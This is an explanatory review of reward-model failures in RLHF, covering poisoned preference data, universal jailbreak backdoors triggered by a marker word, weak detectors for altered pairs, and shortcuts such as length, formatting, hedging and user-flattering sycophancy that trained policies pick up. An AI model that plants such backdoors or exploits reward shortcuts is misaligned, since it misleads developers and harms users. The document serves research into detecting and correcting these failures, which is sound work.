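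The trained policy's answers to "How" prompts averaged 81 tokens (words or parts of words), up from 65, but its other answers also grew, from 62 to 71. So even a preference that is largely confined to one kind of prompt in the reward model can affect the policy's behaviour on other prompts.

A change in preference is harder to detect from aggregate accuracy when it depends on a rarer word. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) altered training data so that reward models would prefer harmful answers when an arbitrary marker word was present. With 0.5% of the data altered, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.5% on ordinary pairs but fell from 73.3% to 42.5% on pairs with the marker. A 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 1.6 points on ordinary pairs and 31 points on marked ones.

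*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined a published reward model from the same experiments, trained with 10% of its data altered. The model picked the better answer in 73.9% of HH-RLHF test pairs about harmlessness. Adding the marker to the prompt reversed its choice in 92.5% of the pairs it had got right. The marker also reversed 96.9% of its correct choices on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions designed to catch common misconceptions.

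The study also ran this reward model on RewardBench 2, without the marker:

| Subset | Accuracy of the altered 7B reward model (%) |
|---|---|
| Safety | 71.8 |
| Focus | 42.8 |
| Factuality | 33.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 31.2 |
| Math | 19.1 |
| Ties | 0.0 |

This is a weak reward model, and Safety is its best subset by a wide margin. It scored twice as high there as Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety, which got 35.1%. Anyone choosing between the two by Safety score would have picked the one with the hidden preference for harmful answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* has no RewardBench 2 scores for an unaltered version of the model, so the tampering may not have caused the poor results in the other subsets. Rando and Tramèr's own comparison is better evidence of how tampering affects accuracy. Their 7-billion-parameter model with 10% altered data scored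 74.1% on ordinary pairs, a point above the unaltered one.

### Looking for the altered pairs

If accuracy doesn't reveal the change, a developer might look for it in the training data. Baumgärtner and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to find there, because their added answers closely resembled the originals in meaning and wording. They based this on measures of text similarity and did not run a detector.

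Other researchers have tested filters and detectors for altered preference data, with poor results. *RLHFPoison* includes a filter based on the training loss. After filtering, the longer answer still won 49.5% of the time, compared with 50.2% without the filter and 41.5% for the unaltered reward model. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors on altered preference pairs for reward models that score generated images. When set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary pairs, the detectors that used reward scores caught at most 8.6% of the altered ones, only slightly more than the 5% that random flagging would catch.

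Examining the reward model's internal activity has worked better, at least when researchers knew what to look for. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A classifier trained on those features could tell pairs with the marker from pairs without it 92.7% of the time, compared with 54.3% using the raw internal activity. But the classifier was trained on examples that contained the marker, and a developer who had such examples would already know about the problem. It also detects suspicious inputs at test time and does not find the altered pairs in the training data.

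Shi and colleagues applied a similar method to the data. They used the features to find the 4% of pairs that contributed least to safe behaviour, or worked against it, and removed them. Safety accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger, and Chat accuracy also rose by more than a point. They had to choose safety as the quality to check before they could select which pairs to remove.

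### Larger models and natural data

The altered text reward models in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, and many were built from language models released in 2022 or 2023. It is uncertain whether larger reward models would resist such changes. The best available evidence comes from language models trained directly on altered preference data, without a reward model. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 language models this way and found that larger ones were not always more resistant. Each doubling of the altered share of the data increased the effect by about the same amount.

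More recent work found similar results. *PoisonForge* (2026) covers 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They were trained to follow instructions on data in which ten examples, or 1%, had been altered to insert a chosen name in certain tasks. On average, the models inserted the name in 38.8% of the targeted cases, with no consistent relationship to model size. The name appeared in only 0.47% of other cases, and scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within a point of the original. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained with DPO on data with 10% of the pairs altered learned the intended negative attitude towards AI and still improved on the ordinary benchmark. These results make it unlikely that size alone protects a reward model, but none of them comes from a reward model, which learns a different task.

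The experiments also covered a narrow range of traits: names, formats, length, safety and marker words, all of which the researchers could insert or identify fairly reliably. A preference for flattery or false confidence would be harder to isolate in both the training data and the test. The added pairs all favored the same direction, whereas real annotators disagree and a trait that wins in one pair may lose in the next. A small, consistent set of examples probably has more influence than the same number of ordinary ones.

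Still, a strong preference can develop without deliberate additions. Zhang and colleagues tested FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, a reward model trained on a large mixture of public preference data. It chose the version with bold text over an otherwise identical answer 95.5% of the time, more often than any of the reward models they had deliberately altered.

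## Shortcuts that raise benchmark accuracy

In most of the experiments above, the added preference barely changed accuracy. Learning a spurious correlation can even raise accuracy if the test data contain it too. Researchers call the correlated trait a shortcut. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity, markers of confidence and template-like phrases as common shortcuts in reward models.

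### A rule that looks only at length

Suppose that the better answer is the longer one in 80% of preference pairs. A reward model that could see only which answer is longer would learn to give the longer one a lead of

log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39,

because at that lead the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a win 80% of the time, and any other lead gives a higher loss. On 1,000 test pairs from the same source, this model gets 800 right. The 200 it gets wrong are exactly the pairs in which the better answer is shorter. A rival that reads the answers and picks the better one 75% of the time, whatever their length, would lose to it on this test. If only half of the better answers were longer, the rival would win by 75% to 50%.

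Most reward models combine some judgement of quality with some reliance on length. Suppose the rival acquires a bonus for length, and now gets 85% of the pairs right when the better answer is longer but only 50% when it is shorter. Its accuracy is

0.8 · 85 + 0.2 · 50 = 78,

three points higher than before, although it now does no better than a coin flip where length misleads. In general, if the bonus adds g points where the better answer has the trait and costs l points where the worse answer has it, then

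change in accuracy = q · g − (1 − q) · l,

where q is the share of pairs in which the better answer has the trait. At q = 0.8, accuracy rises unless the loss is at least four times the gain. In the earlier example with lists, q was 0.5 and the two effects cancelled.

### Surface cues in RewardBench 2

A benchmark built separately from the training data can also contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched RewardBench 2 for them. A language model read examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false, such as "has more than 300 words". *UNMASK* ran the programs on each subset and kept a pattern if it correlated with the "better" or "worse" label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part, after correcting for the number of patterns tested.

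They measured the strength of each link by its odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the odds ratio compares the odds with and without the pattern:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

where p₁ is the share of answers with the pattern that have the label, and p₀ is the share among answers without it. A ratio of 1 means no link. In the Focus subset, 82% of answers with more than 300 words were bad ones, which gives odds of about 4.6. The odds ratio was 6.39, so the odds for shorter answers were about 0.71, meaning that about 42% of them were bad. An answer of 300 words or fewer was therefore the good one about 58% of the time, compared with 18% for a longer answer.

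| Subset | Patterns that passed | Example | Label it goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Worse | 6.39 |
| Safety | 61 | An apology, such as "sorry" | Better | 25.5 |
| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Better | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headings | Better | 2.83 |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Worse | 2.00 |
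| Precise instruction following | 0 of 95 | – | – | – |

The highest odds ratio, 161, was in the Safety subset, for answers that used a refusal phrase in response to prompts about personal information. Every held-out answer with this pattern was good. When a pattern has almost no counterexamples, a few cases can change the odds ratio enormously, so 161 does not mean that this cue matters six times as much as an apology. Refusing also makes an answer good in this subset, so a reward model has to favour refusals to do well, but it doesn't have to favour apologies. A reward model with a bonus for "sorry" would score higher on Safety but could also prefer an apology to a useful answer when the request is harmless.

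In the Focus and Ties subsets, longer answers tend to be worse, the reverse of the example above. Favouring short answers would therefore raise a reward model's accuracy on both subsets, and favouring long answers would lower it.

None of the 95 candidate patterns passed in the instruction-following subset. Either that subset has no surface cues, or short programs of this kind cannot express them.

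These results describe the benchmark, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses the cues. They did test two older text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They edited each of ten patterns out of the text and checked whether the prediction changed. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no reliable effect on either model, so a strong link in the data doesn't prove that a model has learned it.

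### Crossing content with style

Testing whether a reward model relies on style requires pairs in which style favors one answer and correctness favors the other. Many benchmarks have few such pairs. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) points out that benchmark makers often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so the strong model's style can reveal which answer is labeled better.

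Liu and colleagues used more than 1,300 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code and safety, and had GPT-4o write both the correct and the wrong answer for most of them. They produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy covers the three comparisons in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "Normal" the three in which the styles match, and "Hard" the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

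An answer's content can have little effect on the score a reward model gives it. One model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a version that named the wrong quantum effect, and 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake.

| Reward model, 2024 | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
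| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy, but it scored below chance on Hard comparisons, where style favoured the wrong answer. In mathematics, its accuracy on these comparisons was 28.4%. SOLAR, by contrast, did better when the correct answer was plainer.

These figures also show that a benchmark's mix of pairs can decide which model ranks higher. If 80% of the pairs were Easy and 20% Hard, the Skywork model would beat Nemotron 80.5% to 76.0%. With equal numbers of each, Nemotron would lead 68.6% to 67.8%.

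RM-Bench scores also correlated more strongly with the performance of trained policies (0.55) than scores on the first RewardBench did (0.21). But Liu and colleagues compared only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

More recently, *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported similar RM-Bench results for six reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their average accuracy was 88.1% on Easy comparisons and 46.2% on Hard ones. One of them, which Ai2 released alongside RewardBench 2, scored 90.7% and 43.8%.

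The researchers then weakened the shortcut by switching off ten internal features that responded to Markdown, which they had found with a sparse autoencoder. Average Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points, Easy accuracy fell by 5.1, and Normal accuracy fell by 1.0. On the mix of 80% Easy and 20% Hard pairs, this change would lower total accuracy from 79.7% to 77.1%. A developer who compared only the totals would reject the changed reward model, even though it had become better at judging content when style misleads.

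### Five biases in five reward models

Reward models may also use shortcuts other than formatting and length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for five kinds of bias. Three models came from the same Skywork series, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Another came from Ai2, and the last was a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. Four of the five tests used questions with known answers, so the researchers could change how an answer was worded, or what surrounded it, and still know whether it was right.

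To test the effect of length, they collected a wrong answer and a correct answer for each school mathematics problem. The wrong answers averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171. They then had a language model expand the correct answers to an average of 477 words. Each reward model had to score the correct answer above the wrong one. The last column of the table shows the results after a correction explained below.

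| Reward model | Correct answer short | Correct answer long | Correct answer long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Ai2 Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model comes close to the length-only rule, since its 83.7% came almost entirely from length and it performed at chance when the two answers had similar lengths. The four newer models erred in the opposite direction, often scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. This penalty on length doesn't apply to all text, since Skywork-Llama-8B's scores on RewardBench 2 answers still tended to rise with length (rank correlation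 0.27).

Expressions of doubt had a larger effect. When the researchers began the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. The reward models mostly scored wrong answers higher without the hedge too. On a multiple-choice version of the mathematics problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version only 0.7% of the time.

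The order of the options also mattered. When a question listed four possible answers in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. Its accuracy on another set of tasks was the same in both cases.

Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, by taking questions that a reward model got right and adding a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The rate at which reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer ranged from 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa. The model from Ai2, the group that built RewardBench 2, did so 58% of the time.

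In the fifth test, the researchers checked whether reward models give higher rewards to text in the style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, they measured how much more probability each of ten language models assigned to the text than the others did, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers did not match the answers for quality, so a style could correlate with higher rewards partly because answers in that style were better.

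### Removing a bias from the activations

Fein and colleagues' correction changes a reward model's internal activity without retraining it. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over long correct answers, subtracted the average over short correct answers, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, p, is a direction that roughly represents length. They then removed the part of h that lies along it:

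h_new = h − (p · h) p.

The reward model computes its score from h_new. If length affects the score mainly through this direction, the length bias should shrink while everything else stays the same.

The method raised accuracy on long correct answers by 8 to 19 points for three of the newer models, and cut the average penalty for hedging to below 2 points in every model. Results for answer order were mixed. When Fein and colleagues tried the method on how reward models respond to stated confidence levels, fully removing the direction improved one Skywork model and made another worse, apparently because the direction also contained useful information.

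Sycophancy was hard to correct because agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right. The researchers could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm. They class sensitivity to model style as similarly hard to remove, because style is closely tied to content. They also warn that removing one cue can make a reward model rely more on another.

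Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the correction and 69.3% after length was removed, so reward models with very different length biases scored almost the same. Fein and colleagues checked only that accuracy had not fallen by more than 5 points, a generous margin when the top five models on the leaderboard were about 5 points apart. The 0.8-point fall could reflect a small loss of judgement or the loss of a shortcut, and it is impossible to tell which from average accuracy alone.

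### Who wrote the answer and who judged it

Some shortcuts come from the way a dataset was put together. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for these by training the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset. Each preference pair was in 20 subsets and absent from five, which let them calculate

memorization = P(right order | pair in training) − P(right order | pair held out),

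where P is the average probability that the reward models gave to the correct order. A high value means that a reward model gets the pair right only if it has trained on it. They then checked which properties of the answers, prompts and users predicted each term.

In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, one of the strongest predictors was which models had written the two answers. The reward models favoured language models that users generally favoured. When one of these lost a comparison, the reward models did moderately worse on the pair if they had trained on it and much worse if they had not. They seem to have learned to favour answers from certain language models and memorized the exceptions. That rule would raise accuracy on a random test set from PRISM, which has the same 21 language models with roughly the same success rates. It would help little in comparing two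 answers from a new policy, because the same model wrote both.

The other dataset, COMMUNITY, has four answers to each prompt, all from one language model, so the reward models could not predict preferences from which model wrote an answer. On this dataset, they did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators added to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in English proficiency or topics discussed, and concluded that the reward models had memorized something specific to this group.

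The reward models also learned to favour compliance. They applied this to new pairs, but had to memorize the cases in which the refusal was preferred. Favouring compliance would lower accuracy on RewardBench 2's Safety subset, where refusals are the correct choice, so whether a shortcut raises accuracy depends on the test.

These findings are associations, and the estimates are noisy because each pair has only five held-out runs. A smaller set of runs with a larger reward model led to the same conclusions. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on whole groups of users or language models that are absent from the training data.

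### When a preference is not a fault

Some of these "biases" may reflect what people want. Readers may find a list easier to use, and a longer answer may contain more information. If annotators preferred the longer answer in 80% of pairs because they valued the extra detail, a reward model that ignored length would discard useful information.

An odds ratio can't show whether a cue is legitimate. Ravuru and Srivastava illustrate this with film reviews, where words such as "superb" had odds ratios of around 5. These words predict a positive label because reviewers use them to express a positive opinion.

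Asking people about the trait in isolation can settle the question. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one trait, then rewrote the result to weaken that trait, so both versions in each pair were rewritten by the model. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

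The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people chose it at a similar rate, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. A tester who looked only at the 89.5% would have thought the preference for lists was the worst bias.

A slight preference in the training data may become a consistent one in a reward model's scores. In a sample of 2,500 pairs that the reward models had trained on, when only one answer had jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learned a small bonus for jargon from such pairs would give the answer with jargon only a slightly better than even chance of winning. But if two answers are otherwise equal, even a tiny bonus makes the one with jargon score higher every time.

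Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the trait lost. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already favored lists about as much as people did and favored agreement with the user somewhat less than people did, so the extra training moved them further from human preferences on both. RewardBench scores barely changed, so they did not reflect the improvements or the damage.

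Questions with known answers avoid much of this dispute. Fein and colleagues object to a preference for length only when it leads a reward model to choose a wrong answer over a correct one, which is a mistake whatever readers think of length. RM-Bench applies this standard less cleanly because its short answers are summaries. In the chat portion, they average 40 tokens, compared with about 350 to 490 for the detailed versions. A reader might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one error to a single correct sentence. The pairs that *SteerRM* used to find formatting features control content more tightly, since the two versions have the same words and differ only in Markdown.

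Open-ended requests often have no correct answer to hold fixed, so human judgement is the only standard available. Bharadwaj and colleagues' judgements cover single questions in English, and an average preference may not apply to every prompt. In their sample of training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference as a fixed bonus for lists will apply it even to a condolence letter.

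## What policy optimization does with errors that accuracy misses

A small fixed bonus for lists can go unnoticed in a reward model and still cause training to fill a chatbot's answers with lists. A larger error can have no visible effect after training. The outcome depends on the size of the bonus and on how often the policy shows the rewarded trait before training starts.

### From 1% of answers to 60%

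The usual training objective, average reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution. For a single prompt x, let

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting the result into the objective gives

λ · log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy for this objective, and training moves towards it.

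Now suppose that answers with some trait get a bonus b and otherwise score like the rest. The bonus multiplies the weight of each of these answers by exp(b/λ), so

odds of the trait at the optimum = odds at the start × exp(b / λ).

If 1% of the reference policy's answers name a brand, the odds are 1 to 99. With b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148. The odds become 1.5 to 1, and the brand appears in 60% of answers.

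The share stops rising at 60% because the penalty rises too. At 60%, the policy gets an average bonus of 0.60 points and a penalty of 0.42, for a net gain of 0.18. If it named the brand every time, the bonus would be 1 point and the penalty 0.92, for a net gain of only 0.08.

The table shows the share of answers with the trait at the optimum when the starting share is 1%. The right-hand column uses Malik and colleagues' λ of 0.05.

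| Bonus b | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| 0.25 | 3.4% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 60% | over 99.9% |

With λ = 0.05, a bonus of 0.25 is enough to reach 60% but is too small to reverse the kettle pair, where the lead was 0.8.

Traits that make answers worse spread less. If the reward model subtracts c points for the loss of quality, the multiplier becomes exp((b − c)/λ). With b = 1, c = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the brand ends up in 11% of answers. If c is larger than b, the trait becomes rarer than at the start, though still more common than without the bonus.

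### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling has no penalty, and N limits how far a trait can spread. If answers with the trait always outscore the others, the system picks one whenever the N samples include one, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N,

where p is the trait's share of the policy's answers. A 1% trait rises to 15% at N = 16, 47% at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256.

A bonus too small to guarantee the top score has a much smaller effect. Suppose the scores of a policy's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve, and the bonus equals one standard deviation. At N = 64, the trait then rises from 1% to only about 7%, because the best of 63 ordinary answers usually outscores a single answer with this modest bonus.

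However large the reward bonus for a trait, best-of-N sampling can make the trait at most N times as common. At N = 64, a trait found in one answer in a million stays below 64 in a million. Repeated rounds of rejection sampling remove this limit. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiment, praise for one name appeared in every answer after three rounds.

The optimum of the KL-penalized objective has no such limit either. With b = 1 and λ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million, so even the one-in-a-million trait would appear in nearly all outputs. But real training runs stop long before reaching this optimum.

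### Why rare errors may have almost no effect

Shang and colleagues studied which answers gain probability during training, using a simplified model. It has one prompt, a fixed set of possible answers and no KL penalty, and training takes very small steps using exact averages instead of samples. Each answer has an internal score called a logit, and the policy turns the logits into probabilities. If answers share no features, the logit of answer y changes at the rate

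π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

The first factor makes rare answers slow to spread. In the simplest case there are two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the good one is rare at first:

| Starting probability of the good answer | Training time to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 54 |
| 0.1% | 506 |
| 0.01% | 5,009 |

The units of time are arbitrary, but an answer that is ten times rarer takes nearly ten times as long. An answer that starts at 1% takes almost half of its 54 units to reach 2%.

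Shang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take two policies with the same starting point, and train one on the true reward and the other on a reward that is wrong about some set of answers by at most Δ. If the starting probability of the whole set is at most

2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

then until time T the two policies never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any group of answers. B is the length of the longest feature vector, a list of numbers that describes an answer. With B = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the set may have a starting probability of up to 4.5 in a million for T = 1, but only 2 in 10 billion for T = 2.

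This theorem is compatible with the formula for the optimum, in which a given bonus multiplies the odds of every trait by the same factor, however rare the trait is. The formula describes where training would end if it ran to convergence, while the theorem describes how far it gets by time T. The permitted starting probability shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out any particular end state.

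Real training runs are short in this sense. When Shang and colleagues trained actual language models, they went through about 9,800 prompts twice and sampled four answers each time, for a total of roughly 78,000 answers. A trait found in 1% of answers would appear about 780 times in a run of that length, but a one-in-a-million answer would have less than an 8% chance of appearing even once, and the algorithm can't directly reinforce an answer it never samples.

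The effect of a narrow shift depends on the total probability of all the answers it affects. Any one 200-word answer is extremely improbable, but the policy may use a list in a third of its answers. A network also shares features across answers and prompts, so reinforcing a list in one answer makes lists more likely elsewhere. The theory covers only a single prompt, and Shang and colleagues leave interactions between prompts to future work. Their result is therefore reassuring about traits the starting policy almost never shows, but much less so about formatting, tone or length.

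The second factor in the growth rate makes another kind of error mostly harmless. An answer whose reward is below the policy's average generally loses probability, even if the reward model has overrated it. In the kettle example, a bonus of 0.5 raised the weaker answer's score from 0.4 to 0.9. If the policy's answers to that question average 1.0, training still makes this answer rarer, but more slowly. However, if an answer shares many features with high-scoring ones, its probability can rise along with theirs.

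### Errors that help and correct rankings that hurt

Some errors speed up training. One of Shang and colleagues' simulations has five possible answers:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | −1 |
| Three bad ones | 15% each | −1 | −1 |

With the true reward, the average reward at the start is 0, so the mediocre answer's logit grows at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the best answer's at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The policy comes to give mostly the mediocre answer, the best answer becomes even rarer, and training stalls. With the altered reward, the average at the start is −0.9 and only the best answer is above it, so its probability rises from the start.

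The altered reward is less accurate, correctly ordering only four of the seven pairs with different true rewards, because it gives the mediocre answer the same score as the bad ones. It still leads to the best answer sooner, and Shang and colleagues prove that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The delay also depends on the answers' features. If the best and mediocre answers have similar features, progress towards one can help the other, but if their features point in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the best answer.

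The same mechanism can make an error harmful even when the error doesn't lower accuracy. Suppose the answer with a reward of 0.8 is really as bad as the others, and the reward model overrates it because of its confident tone. The best answer still scores higher, so the reward model correctly ranks any test pair that compares the two. But the confident answer is ten times as common as the best one at the start of training, and training can stall around it in the same way.

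Shang and colleagues found similar behaviour in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the policy trained with partial credit sometimes learned only that one. With the stricter reward, the policy could learn both, but not reliably. In one setting, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

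### When a small bonus supplies most of the signal

The size of a bonus also matters relative to the other differences in reward. Razin and colleagues measure these by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly chosen answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

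(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Accuracy does not limit the delay. Razin and colleagues show that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than another that gets almost every pair wrong. A reward model can also have high variance on one policy's answers and low variance on another's, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

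The variance also shows how much of the training signal comes from a narrow shift. A bonus b for a trait found in a share p of answers adds b² · p(1 − p) to the variance, if the trait is unrelated to the rest of the score. Suppose the rest of the score has a standard deviation of 0.2, or a variance of 0.04. A bonus of 0.4 for a trait found in half the answers adds another 0.04, so the trait accounts for half of the total variance. If only 1% of answers have the trait, it accounts for about 4%.

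Some training algorithms magnify small differences. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common one, samples a group of answers to each prompt and rescales their rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, write the rescaled reward as

(reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a small constant).

Suppose the reward model gives eight answers the same score, except that one names a brand and gets a bonus of 0.05. Ignoring the small constant, its rescaled reward is 2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. A bonus of 5 would give the same numbers, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. On prompts where the reward model would otherwise score the answers almost equally, a tiny bonus can therefore produce as strong an update as a large difference in quality. In practice the eight scores would differ a little for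 other reasons, which weakens the effect.

### Traits that spread without a bonus

A trait can also become more common when the reward model has no preference for it. Soubki and colleagues describe this with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to explain how the average of a trait changes in an evolving population. Let s be 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. Then

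change in the trait's share = covariance of ω and s.

If 1% of answers have the trait and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, the covariance is 0.015 − 0.01 = 0.005, and the share rises to 1.5%. The equation holds whatever made those answers more likely. The reward model may favour the trait, or the trait may be more common in answers that score well for other reasons. If no answer has the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread.

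To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Prompts included a hint from the user, except in one condition without hints, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 updates, they measured how often a wrong hint changed the model's answer. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the model followed almost every wrong hint. When 10% or 25% were correct, or when training included no hints, wrong hints had almost no effect.

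A guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time earns more reward on average. The reward was never wrong, and an audit of it would have found no preference for agreeing with the user, yet the trained model almost always agreed with users. A trait in a trained policy therefore does not prove that the reward model shifted.

The covariances predicted the measured change in hint-following to within 0.033 on a scale where full compliance is close to 1. They also predicted how internal features of a second, larger model changed during training on school mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and observed changes. However, calculating ω requires the policy from both before and after the update, so the equation can only explain a change that has already happened.

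*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. According to the paper, most arguments about these pressures have been qualitative, which makes them hard to compare or test.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

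If accuracy misses so much about training, it should be a poor guide to which reward model produces the best policy. Researchers have mostly found this to be true for policy optimization, but not for best-of-N.

Malik and colleagues tested both. For best-of-N, they generated 16 answers to each question with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and used each of 113 reward models to select one. The questions came from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average result on these benchmarks. The Factuality subset was the best single predictor, and the Math subset was especially informative about mathematics and coding.

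Researchers trained the same language model with PPO against each of 17 reward models. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models with very low scores on RewardBench 2 tended to produce worse policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. These policies roughly matched the 60.3 average of a policy trained with DPO on the same preference data.

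PPO results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families or training stages, even if the reward model had a high score. They also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the published reward model.

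In their PPO experiments, Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate version of each policy across several settings. This is reasonable for comparing what reward models can achieve, but it leaves out any decline later in training, when behavior favored by a narrow bonus would have had more time to spread.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with each of several reward models and entered the resulting policies in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Among the top reward models of the time, those that scored higher on the first version of RewardBench tended to produce policies that did worse in the arena.

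One explanation they offer is that many benchmarks use unnatural mistakes, made by deliberately damaging a good answer or altering the prompt. Their own benchmark has 16,038 pairs with votes from arena users, plus 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from a single language model. They checked these answers for correctness automatically. Picking the best of 32 answers moves a policy about as far from its starting point as PPO typically does, so these answers also test whether a reward model holds up under optimization. On programming problems, many reward models eventually made worse choices as the number of answers grew.

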